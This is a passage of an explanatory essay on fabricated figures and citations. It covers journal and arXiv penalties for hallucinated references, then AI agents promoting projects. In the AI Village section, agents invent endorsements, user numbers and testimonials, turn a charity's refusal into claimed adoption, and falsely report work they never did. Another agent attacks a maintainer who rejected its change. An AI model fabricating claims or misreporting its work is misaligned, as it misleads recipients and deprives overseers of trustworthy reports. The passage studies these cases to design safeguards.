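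An AI detector would not help with any of these decisions. The annotated copy exposes the 23.4% figure by leaving a blank for the owner to fill, whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence.

Other publications ask for links in the text. *War on the Rocks* asks writers to link any factual statement where possible, placing the link on the words a reader might use to search for the source. If the source isn't online, as with an interview, the writer should try to identify it in the sentence. The editors explain that links make fact-checking easier and force writers to make sure of their facts. The Inquirer and the Washington Examiner ask for links for the same practical reason, but neither describes its checking in as much detail as the Times.

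Even when a newspaper requires sources, a writer can ask a chatbot to supply the links, and these may lead to real pages that don't support the claims. Someone still has to open each source and check it. Nobody appears to have measured how many invented figures such checks catch, at the Times or anywhere else.

The Times also holds the writer ultimately responsible for accuracy. It adds a permanent correction for any error it finds after publication, and considers past errors when the same person submits again. A contributor who has already checked a draft claim by claim has most of the annotated copy ready before an editor asks for it.

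## What journals, conferences and preprint servers do about invented references

Many newspapers want to know whether AI wrote any part of an op-ed. Research venues are more likely to let authors write with AI, but they treat a fabricated citation as an offence whether a person or an AI invented it. Their rules also cover persuasive writing, since journals publish editorials and commentaries.

### arXiv's one-year ban

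On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced on X that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. The technology site 404 Media quotes his examples, which include a hallucinated reference and a leftover comment from the model that the data in a table are illustrative and the author should fill in the real numbers.

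arXiv allows authors to use AI but asks them to report significant use, and it holds every author responsible for everything in the paper. The ban is a way of enforcing its existing standards, according to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers.

It's less clear what happens after the year is up. Dietterich said that banned authors could then post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted. Two months later arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder policy to CERN Courier. He said that authors can ask for reinstatement, only some have to submit peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. Nature reports that moderators also consider appeals.

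The ban normally covers all the co-authors, because arXiv holds everyone who agreed to be listed jointly responsible. For a collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration itself.

### What conferences do

ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, applied its rule to papers it had already accepted. While checking the final versions for its 2026 conference, the programme chairs found more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent works. Software flagged suspect citations, and senior members of the programme committee reviewed each one before the chairs rejected the papers.

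Under their statement, a reference to a nonexistent work breaks the conference's ethics policy, "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". ACL's executive later decided that the authors must start again through the normal resubmission process, but the statement doesn't mention a ban.

ICLR also counts hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics, and rejects papers that contain them without a full review (a "desk rejection"). EMNLP, another language-technology conference, goes further. It may reject a paper with any unverifiable reference and bar all its authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences, according to GPTZero, which supplies its reference checker. Senior organisers examine each flagged entry first, but "unverifiable" is still a broader test than ACL's, because a genuine report from a small institute can be impossible to verify.

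NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has been less decisive. An outside analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers it accepted in 2025, and the board responded that it was monitoring how authors use language models. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, includes the criticism that the leadership seemed unsure whether to retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

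### How much gets through

These rules have little effect if nobody finds the references. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted arXiv papers with 30,981 manuscripts that moderators rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, about 2.2% of references in the rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But because accepted papers vastly outnumber rejected ones, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations still passed moderation.

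Moderators weren't systematically checking reference lists, so they stopped the 21.2% largely by rejecting papers for other faults. The data end more than eight months before Dietterich announced the ban, so they can't show whether it works, but they would be a useful baseline for testing it.

Peer review did no better at removing invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived. They had started with 9,245 such preprints, of which 3,992 had appeared in a journal or conference by December 2025, and could obtain 2,241 of those from PubMed Central's open collection (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*). The 85.3% therefore covers only published papers, and journals may have rejected others with worse reference lists.

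A journal's impact ranking is only a rough guide to how common hallucinated references are in its papers. Among biomedical journals, they were most common in the bottom tenth and least common in the top tenth. In the journals between, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

A venue that checks for invented references has to deal with many false alarms. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from six ACL-family conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Those papers contain more than 740,000 references, so the researchers considered only those that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue, and used software to search four databases for their titles. This left 4,104 unmatched references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked each paper's unmatched references by hand until they had either confirmed a hallucination or cleared the paper.

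The search confirmed 295 papers with at least one hallucinated reference. More than half, 154, came from EMNLP 2025, where they made up 3.7% of all papers. The true total is probably higher, because the search covered only some kinds of reference.

Only one flagged paper in ten turned out to contain a hallucinated reference. A venue could flag a paper only when several of its references had no match, but then it would miss most of the affected papers:

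| Unmatched references needed to flag a paper | Papers flagged | Confirmed | Flags that were right | Share of the 295 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2,950 | 295 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 or more | 694 | 172 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 or more | 168 | 96 | 57% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% | 20% |

Sakai and colleagues recommend a closer look at any paper with three or four unmatched references. That is a sensible starting point, but nearly a quarter of the papers flagged for four or more unmatched references contained no invented ones.

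### An editorial by a journal's own editors

In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published *The examined institution*, an editorial by the journal's editors, Anastasia Christou and Steve Lambert, and its deputy editor, Rosalind Latiner Raby (Christou, Raby and Lambert, 2026). They argue that academic freedom is not a politically neutral idea and that its current crisis especially threatens research on marginalised communities. They call on education journals to "resist the language of neutrality". The editorial is advocacy, but it has a scholarly reference list.

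Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. One credited John Skrentny, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, with a 2025 article on self-censorship. Skrentny told the site that he hadn't written it and had never submitted anything to the journal named. Another credited Brendan Cantwell, who studies higher education at Michigan State University, with a paper on academic freedom that he hadn't written. A third gave the correct title and journal for an article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but listed the wrong authors.

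The text also paraphrased passages from real articles and credited them to fabricated ones. For instance, it credited a passage from Baak's article to the nonexistent Cantwell paper. Deleting the fake reference would have left Baak's work uncredited, so someone would have had to find out where the passage came from to correct the sentence.

Many of the editorial's Google Scholar links led to notices that the article could not be found, so anyone who had clicked on them before publication would have seen that something was wrong.

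The editors have said little in public. Lambert told Retraction Watch in September that he couldn't comment until the publisher, Taylor & Francis, had finished its investigation, and neither Christou nor Raby replied. The publisher asked all three for details that would verify the references. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that their answers didn't address the publisher's concerns and that it retracted the editorial on 12 November, six months after publication.

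It isn't publicly known whether AI produced the references, and Retraction Watch notes only that fake references can be a sign of AI use. Taylor & Francis didn't have to settle the question, because in this case it required the authors to show that their references were sound and retracted the piece when they couldn't.

A retraction notice may never reach the scholars who were falsely cited. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to all six scholars whom a retracted article had wrongly cited, to apologise and tell them about the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). A charity that had credited an invented study to a real researcher could do the same.

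### How strict should the penalty be?

Dietterich argues for strictness because checking whether a reference exists is easy, so authors who skip it have probably skipped harder checks too. Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had a higher rate of hallucinated references, which fits this argument because moderators mostly rejected them for other reasons, but this is only a correlation. The papers that ACL threw out had all satisfied their reviewers, which could mean that the rest of the work was sound or that the reviewers didn't look closely.

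Fabricated citations also spread. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. A later author who looks up a fake reference may find such an entry and conclude that the work exists. Stopping a fake reference before publication is therefore much better than retracting the paper six months later.

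False positives are the most serious practical objection to automated reference checks. The median paper that Sakai and colleagues studied had 39 references. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references, 32% of papers with 39 genuine references would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99^39). The checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested had error rates far above 1%. Some authors would also get more false flags than others. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the unmatched references in biomedical papers included works from non-English journals, sometimes because the author had translated the title. Human review, as at ACL, is therefore essential before any penalty.

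A false reference can also be an honest mistake, since an author may unknowingly copy an incorrect entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. For this reason, Sakai and colleagues argue that a hallucinated reference alone shouldn't bring immediate penalties, and that venues should first agree on prevention, such as tools for checking references before submission. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of ACL 2026, a conference that rejected more than 100 papers for such references. Times Higher Education's *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* (2026) similarly advises checking whether a person, a tool or a platform caused the error before assuming misconduct.

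This seems a good reason not to call the author a fraud, but a weaker reason to publish the paper. Wherever the reference came from, the author can't have read a work that doesn't exist. Someone who cites a real article with the wrong names may well have read it, so a correction is usually enough.

Penalties would also fall unevenly. On arXiv, last-named authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last-named authors on comparable papers, and about a third had published none. A year's ban followed by compulsory peer review is probably harder on someone starting a career than on a professor with a long record. But these authors are over-represented because they cite more nonexistent works, and by 2025 they were publishing about as much as their peers, so exempting them would leave much of the problem in place.

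Selective enforcement would be harder to defend. One reply to Dietterich's announcement predicted that enforcement would depend on authors' institutions and fame. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that thousands of offending manuscripts may reach arXiv each year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, the ban will hardly deter anyone. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin still welcomes the ban, because she sees paper mills as its main target and authors can appeal.

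The Decoder reports that some researchers also worried that people could abuse the rule by adding others' names to a bad paper. arXiv responded that joint responsibility applies only to authors who consented.

Most of these objections concern punishing people rather than refusing papers. Once someone has confirmed that a cited work doesn't exist, a venue can reject or retract the text without deciding how the reference got there. Before imposing a ban, it should also give the authors a chance to explain, and the penalty should be lighter for one false reference in 40 than for nine in 31.

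Even perfect enforcement would not address real citations that don't support their claims, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common than invented ones and harder to detect. An author afraid of a ban could run a checker and replace every flagged reference with a real paper on the same subject. The new list would pass an existence check at arXiv, ACL or EMNLP, but the claims might have no more support than before.

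## When an AI agent promotes its own project

In most of the cases so far, a person asked an assistant for a text and could read it before anyone else did. An *agent* is an AI system that takes many steps with little or no approval of each one. It can build a product, choose whom to tell about it, and write and send the emails. The agent is then the only one that has seen the results it reports, and its goal depends on persuading people. If it writes that 500 people use the product, perhaps nobody else knows whether that is true.

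The best-documented example comes from the AI Village, an experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Models from several companies each have a computer, an email account and internet access. They share a group chat and pursue goals that the organisers set. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes what happened in autumn 2025, when the agents had work of their own to promote.

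### How a refusal became an endorsement

The agents' first goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person may be eligible for. Opus 4.1 and three other Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5) then emailed charities and other NGOs about the tool. For a later goal, the agents built a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. The four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

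One charity, Heifer International, answered the emails about the benefits tool. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each got a reply, from different representatives, and both replies were refusals. Opus 4.1 read its reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer's polite answer "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the agents then told other organisations the following:

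| Agent | Claim about Heifer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Found the tool "valuable" | Heifer had declined it |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Tested how fast it loads | Another agent, o3, had tested this |
| Haiku 4.5 | Had fully adopted it | None |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programmes | None |
| Opus 4.1 | Had validated it and was deploying it globally | Sonnet 4.5's message, for "validated" only |

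According to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the agents eventually claimed that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and that it had cut manual screening time by 90%. Both figures were invented. Kozobarich also thinks Heifer's refusal was probably automated, in which case nobody there may have looked at the tool.

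The emails about the puzzle game were more accurate at first, although Sonnet 4.5 immediately told one video channel that it had followed the channel "for years". After about five to ten emails, the other agents' claims became inaccurate too. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game nationwide, and Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were using it as a warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers and testimonials from teachers who didn't exist.

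### Why these counts cannot rank the models

GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar faults, including made-up endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and o3 sent none. Tekofsky tentatively calls Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent in the Village up to that point.

Seven emails are too few to show much. If each email independently had a 35% chance of containing something false, an agent would still have about a 5% chance of writing seven truthful ones in a row. The emails weren't independent, either. The Claude models averaged about 75 attempts each, and the false claims in their puzzle-game emails mostly appeared after the first five to ten, so Gemini may have stopped before that point.

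There was also only one copy of each model, with one set of notes. A single early mistake in those notes can affect everything the agent writes afterwards, so 75 emails from one agent are closer to one observation than to 75. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes the Village as proof that a behaviour can occur, not a measurement of how often it does. To rank the models, someone would have to run many fresh copies of each on the same task and have them write the same number of emails.

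### How the claims drifted

A claim can lose its source in an agent's notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent in the Village stops roughly every 40 actions to write down what to keep. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that when the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. It then starts the next session from the shorter version.

Kozobarich points out that such summaries tend to keep the conclusion and drop the doubts and reasoning behind it. If each rewriting has a 90% chance of keeping a caveat such as "but they declined", the chance that the caveat remains after ten rewritings is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The agents wrote the Heifer endorsement into their notes as something to include in all future outreach, so it was much less likely than the caveat to be lost.

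Rewriting can also add content that wasn't in the original. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 noted some discussion threads to avoid because the agents in them were only talking to themselves. Tekofsky reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) that after the notes were compressed, the stated reason was to prevent "context collapse within the simulation".

Lost information can't fully explain the Heifer emails, though. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the refusal and the "social proof" claim, and the agent saw both every time it wrote, but it still used the endorsement.

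Agents also repeat one another. Four agents cited Heifer's support, but all four claims came from Sonnet 4.5's reading of one email. In an earlier project, o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. Counting how many agents believe a claim is therefore useless as a check unless they reached it independently.

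Invented data can also start as placeholders. When o3 couldn't find the data it needed, it often made up something plausible, such as an account name and password when it got stuck creating a Twitter account. Once the word "placeholder" disappears from the notes, the invented data look like any other fact. A person who drafts a pitch with "5,000 users" as a stand-in can make the same mistake, but is more likely to remember typing it.

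The puzzle-game emails are harder to explain, because no misread reply or placeholder seems to have started them. Perhaps each email served as a model for the next, so small exaggerations built up. That would fit the gradual drift, but nobody has tested it. An experiment could compare agents that see all their earlier emails with agents that see none of them.

### Whether the agents meant to deceive

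Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the observers searched this reasoning for plans to lie. In November 2025, they reported finding no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then did so. Their later review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning supersedes that result. They found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did, for instance by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken.

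That is about one summary in 1,700, but the share among false statements could be much higher, because most of the summaries presumably concerned ordinary steps such as clicking a button. The summaries may also omit part of the reasoning, and research on other models has found that written reasoning can leave out the real reason for an answer. A search for stated intent can therefore confirm some deliberate fabrications but can't show that the remaining cases were unintentional.

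Such reasoning may reveal little. Sonnet 3.7's only explanation for its user numbers was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which gives their purpose but doesn't show whether the model registered that it had no such data. The case therefore falls short of strategic deception as Shi and colleagues define it. The numbers would mislead a charity deciding whether to adopt the benefits tool, whether or not the model knew this.

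### The Manchester meetup and other later cases

On 1 April 2026 an agent called Gaskell hosted a technology meetup at a hotel in Manchester. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI agent use messaging services from its owner's device. Three developers had given it an email address, access to LinkedIn and the job of organising the event. The Guardian reported, according to later commentary, that Gaskell contacted about two dozen possible sponsors, falsely implied that the newspaper would cover the event, and tried to arrange £1,426.20 of catering it couldn't pay for. About 50 people came.

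The event's own page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), lists three sponsors and five human speakers, so much of what Gaskell promoted was real. The page doesn't show whether any of those sponsors had received the false claims. It also describes the meetup as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell", which is a promotional claim and needs evidence from someone other than the agent. A Guardian journalist did eventually attend, but that doesn't excuse the earlier claim, because a sponsor deciding whether to pay needs to know what has been agreed so far.

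Unwanted outreach can be a problem even when it is accurate. On Christmas Day 2025, the Village's agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work. Pike was furious. Willison (2025) reconstructed the agent's actions in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent had confirmed that the email went out by checking that its sent folder grew from 58 messages to 59. A person should have judged whether Pike would want the email, but nobody had reviewed it.

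The writer Robin Sloan reports a sharp increase in emails that seem to come from asking an AI to find 500 people and write each a personal note about a new project. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) calls these emails "fundamentally dishonest" because they strain to connect the project with the recipient. Sloan is describing only one inbox, but the complaint also fits Sonnet 4.5's claim to have followed a channel for years.

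An agent may also react badly when its work is turned down. Willison (2026) describes an account, apparently belonging to an AI agent, that offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined the change and then reported that an AI agent had published a hit piece about him.

### How truthfully newer agents report their own work

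An owner who doesn't read every email may rely on the agent's report of what it did. Agents' reports in the Village were often wrong. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up an Instagram page for its online shop, but a fan pointed out that it had done neither. Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests of its own abilities after doing only a fraction of them.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether newer models do better. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and report what they had covered. They compared each report with a complete record of the agent's actions. They gave an agent credit for a file if even one line unique to that file had appeared in its working text.

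In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. Either the report claimed a full review (52.8%) or it failed to mention the gap (27.5%). These are the results for four of the models, with 100 runs each, and for all 12 together:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
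|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Counting only false statements would overstate Grok-4.6's honesty. It made the fewest of these four models, but it left gaps unmentioned in more than half of its runs, and 76% of its incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. An agent promoting a product can likewise mislead its owner by leaving out the refusals it received.

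The false reports concealed real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

Using several agents improved the work more than the reporting. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the models more often opened every file. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83–100% were misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from the agents it delegates to without verifying them. Sonnet 4.5's claim about Heifer spread in much the same way.

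Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so 80.4% isn't a general rate for agents. The agents were also reviewing files, not persuading anyone. But nothing in the prompts pressured them to lie, and they had no product to sell, which makes the result more worrying for an agent that has both a goal and an audience.

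An agent may also invent information when its tools fail. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on simple tasks they were prevented from finishing, for example by a failed download. Several agents wrote a fake file, saved it as though they had downloaded it, and reported success. If Crumb's agent can't open the page that shows how many bakeries use the app, it could similarly make up a number and present it as though it came from that page.

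### A register of approved claims

One safeguard is to keep the facts outside the agent's notes. The owner of Crumb could write a short register of claims, each with its source, which the agent can read but can't change:

| Subject | What the agent may write | Source | What it may not write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results | Waste fell in three of the four bakeries that tried Crumb for a month | Trial notes | "Proven to cut waste" |
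| A bakery chain that declined | Nothing | The chain's email | That it reviewed, tested or approved Crumb |
| Number of users | "We don't have a reliable count yet" | None | Any number |

The source should be the original message or document, because an agent's summary may already contain the mistake. With a register like this, Heifer's email would have stayed attached to every later claim about Heifer. Each entry also needs a date, since a bakery that uses the app in March may have stopped using it by June.

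Nobody appears to have tested a full register on an agent that sends emails for weeks. Some evidence supports parts of it. Models choosing references from a supplied list rarely chose any outside it, but those tasks were short, and Opus 4.1 departed from its own notes.

The entry for the number of users has better support. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases. Adding one sentence to the instructions that named a way to report failure cut this rate roughly tenfold. The sentence worked equally well in three other agent set-ups, and ordinary software can easily find the resulting flag. When agents received an explicit message that a tool had failed, they reported the failure honestly. So Crumb's software should return "user count unavailable" when the page doesn't load, and the agent's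 instructions should include what to write in that case.

### A separate checker

A second system can compare each email with the register before it goes out. It needs the register and the original sources, and it shouldn't accept any of the first agent's claims without checking them. Kozobarich describes a study in which two agents confirmed a conclusion to each other while both relied on the same possibly compromised signal. The conclusion happened to be right, but the second agent's agreement added no evidence for it.

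Other language models are poor judges of text full of confident language, such as a pitch. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Five AI judges tried to tell these false successes from real ones. The best score was 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, because they tended to take confident closing language as a sign that the agent had done the work.

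A much simpler program, trained on examples to recognise telltale word patterns, scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If each system could flag 10% of the conversations for a person to review, the simple program would catch 72% of the false successes and the best AI judge 13%. Half of the simple program's flags would be false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It can help decide what to review first, but it can't approve an email by itself.

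For Crumb, a program could hold back any email containing a number, quotation or organisation name that isn't in the register, without having to judge whether the claim sounds plausible. The program would have caught both "100M+" and "90%". It would miss a false claim without a name or number, such as "many teachers are already using it", so a person still has to read the email.

Letting the recipient check the result may also help. In most of the conversations Advani studied, only the agent could see and change the records, and nearly half of the agents' failures were false successes. In the telephone-support conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result, 3% of failures were false successes. Telephone support was the only such setting and had 15 false successes, so something else about it may explain the difference.

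The Village's 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders used this idea. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro reported $320 from 12 donors and linked to the public donation page, where readers could check the total. The charities that heard about Heifer's supposed endorsement had no such page and would have had to ask Heifer.

### Human approval before sending

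Willison objected to the Village's emails because no person had reviewed them. In response, the organisers first told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. By June 2026 they had also given the agents a tool for requesting approval. Before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text for the organisers to approve or refuse.

This safeguard has had the most real use, but nobody has published how many false claims it stops. According to Binksmith, the organisers judge a message by whether it offers substantial value to the recipient. An email about a useful tool could meet that test and still contain an invented endorsement. The reviewer needs to see the source beside each claim and should refuse the email if a source is missing.

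Another gap is that the Village's agents don't need approval to answer someone who wrote to them first. A journalist who asks how many people play the game is very likely to print the answer, so for Crumb, it would be safer to require approval for any reply that contains a factual claim about the product.

The rule also works only if the agent obeys it. Willison notes that an agent with a computer and full internet access could open a free email account, so removing its official account isn't enough, and some instruction is always necessary. An owner can reduce the risk by giving the agent a tool that only saves drafts and by blocking the websites it doesn't need.

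If a person needs three minutes to compare an email with the register, reviewing 300 emails takes 15 hours. An owner who can spare only one hour a week should let the agent prepare no more than 20 emails a week, or the owner will end up approving emails without checking them.

Approval may also reduce reach. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had cancelled a campaign on one website because of the ban on unsolicited outreach. The fundraiser brought in $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to fewer people following the agents, whose chat no longer included humans, so it can't be used to measure the rule's effect.

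### Correcting messages already sent

If an owner who finds a false claim only stops further emails, the earlier recipients remain misinformed. Tekofsky's report mentions an instruction to stop the unsolicited emails, but no corrections to the people who had already received one. Only a few dozen emails had got through, so one person could have written to all the recipients in an afternoon.

The owner needs a log that links each sent email to the register entries it used, so that if the entry for the trial turns out to be wrong, the owner can find every email that relied on it. The correction should name the false claim and replace it with what is known, for example, "We told you that Heifer International had adopted our tool. In fact, it declined." If the email named another organisation, as the Heifer emails did, the owner should tell that organisation too.

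The owner also has to remove the claim from the agent's notes, the notes of any other agent that repeated it, and old emails the agent may reuse as examples. A correction in the group chat may not be enough. In one Village game, Sonnet 4.5 announced that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped message, but by the end of the day the group doubted its own records. No published test shows how well corrections work for agent outreach, so after correcting a claim, the owner should search the next few drafts for it.

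## Who answers for a false figure

When an invented figure reaches donors, customers or newspaper readers, someone has to correct it, and someone may also have to pay for the harm. These duties don't always fall to whoever is most to blame. If an agency uses AI to write a charity's appeal and lets a made-up statistic through, the agency is more at fault, but only the charity can write to its donors to correct it. It therefore helps to ask what each party could have known and prevented before publication.

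### The person who signs or sends

Whoever signs a text can usually catch an invented figure more easily than anyone who sees it later, because they know what material the assistant had. The owner of Crumb, for example, can, without understanding language models, notice that nobody supplied a 2023 report.

In 2023 a group of Australian accounting academics called for reform of the big consulting firms in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. One of them, James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, had used Google's chatbot Bard for part of it. That November, the Guardian reported that Bard had supplied case studies of misconduct that never happened. The submission accused KPMG of involvement in a wage-theft scandal at the convenience-store chain 7-Eleven. It also claimed that liquidators were suing Deloitte over its audit of Probuild, a collapsed building company that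 Deloitte had never audited.

After the firms complained, Guthrie accepted sole responsibility for the passages from Bard, and the whole group apologised. The firms could hardly have sued for defamation, because parliamentary privilege protects submissions.

Guthrie could have searched for a news story about the lawsuit. The co-authors had less reason to suspect a chatbot, but they could see that the submission accused named firms of serious wrongdoing and could have asked for a source. Under a rule like arXiv's, all of them would be responsible. It seems right to hold them all responsible for correcting the text, but most of the blame belongs to the person who knew where the passages came from.

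### The organisation that benefits

Two years later Deloitte had to answer for invented sources of its own. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte on automated penalties in the welfare system. Deloitte's fee was about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that don't exist, including a book credited to a real law professor. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

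That October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department that commissioned the report put a corrected version online, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted Deloitte to return the whole fee.

Deloitte was in the best position to prevent this, because its staff chose the tool and could have looked up each reference. A partial refund is reasonable if other evidence supports the recommendations. But a client who commissions an expert review is also paying for someone to read the sources the review cites.

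A customer who relies on a false statement may have a separate claim. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

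Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

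To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had been careless, that its statement was untrue or misleading, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

The damages are $20 too low. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but Rivers wrote $1,630.36. Rivers also added $380, $62.12 and $22.11 and got $474.23 instead of $464.23. Anyone with a calculator can trace both mistakes, so they are ordinary errors and not invented figures.

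The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that the ruling didn't come from a court, but still treats the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada also argued its case badly. It relied on contract terms without producing them and didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, so it's unclear whether a language model was involved.

A bakery that sued Crumb over the 23.4% figure would probably struggle to prove reliance, because its owner can see how much bread it throws away. A false claim that the app had halved waste at similar bakeries would be riskier for Crumb. An owner could reasonably buy a subscription because of that claim and lose money when the app didn't work as promised.

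### Advertising needs evidence first

An advertiser can break American law by making an unsupported claim even if no customer has lost money. In a 1984 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) affirmed that advertisers and their agencies must have a reasonable basis for objective claims before publishing them. If an advertisement uses a phrase such as "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC expects the company to have at least the level of support the advertisement claims. For other objective claims, what counts as a reasonable basis depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of getting evidence and the consequences if the claim is false.

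The phrase "according to a 2023 report by the Northfield Food Institute" is a claim that a specific report supports the figure, so the owner of Crumb would need to have that report. Deleting the institute's name would remove that claim, but the owner would still need a reasonable basis for 23.4%, which a chatbot's draft doesn't provide.

An unsupported figure can break this rule even if it is true, because the evidence has to come before the claim. If a university found next year that independent bakeries throw away 23.4% of what they bake, the owner would still have had no basis for the claim when the pitch went out. The rule also covers agencies, so an agency that drafts advertisements with AI can't leave all the checking to its client.

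The FTC still enforces the requirement. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the agency's complaint, the detector was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general writing.

In the United States, the FTC's authority mostly covers organisations run for profit. Deceptive appeals by genuine charities fall mainly to state attorneys general, who enforce laws on fraud and charitable fundraising.

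### Political opinion is much freer

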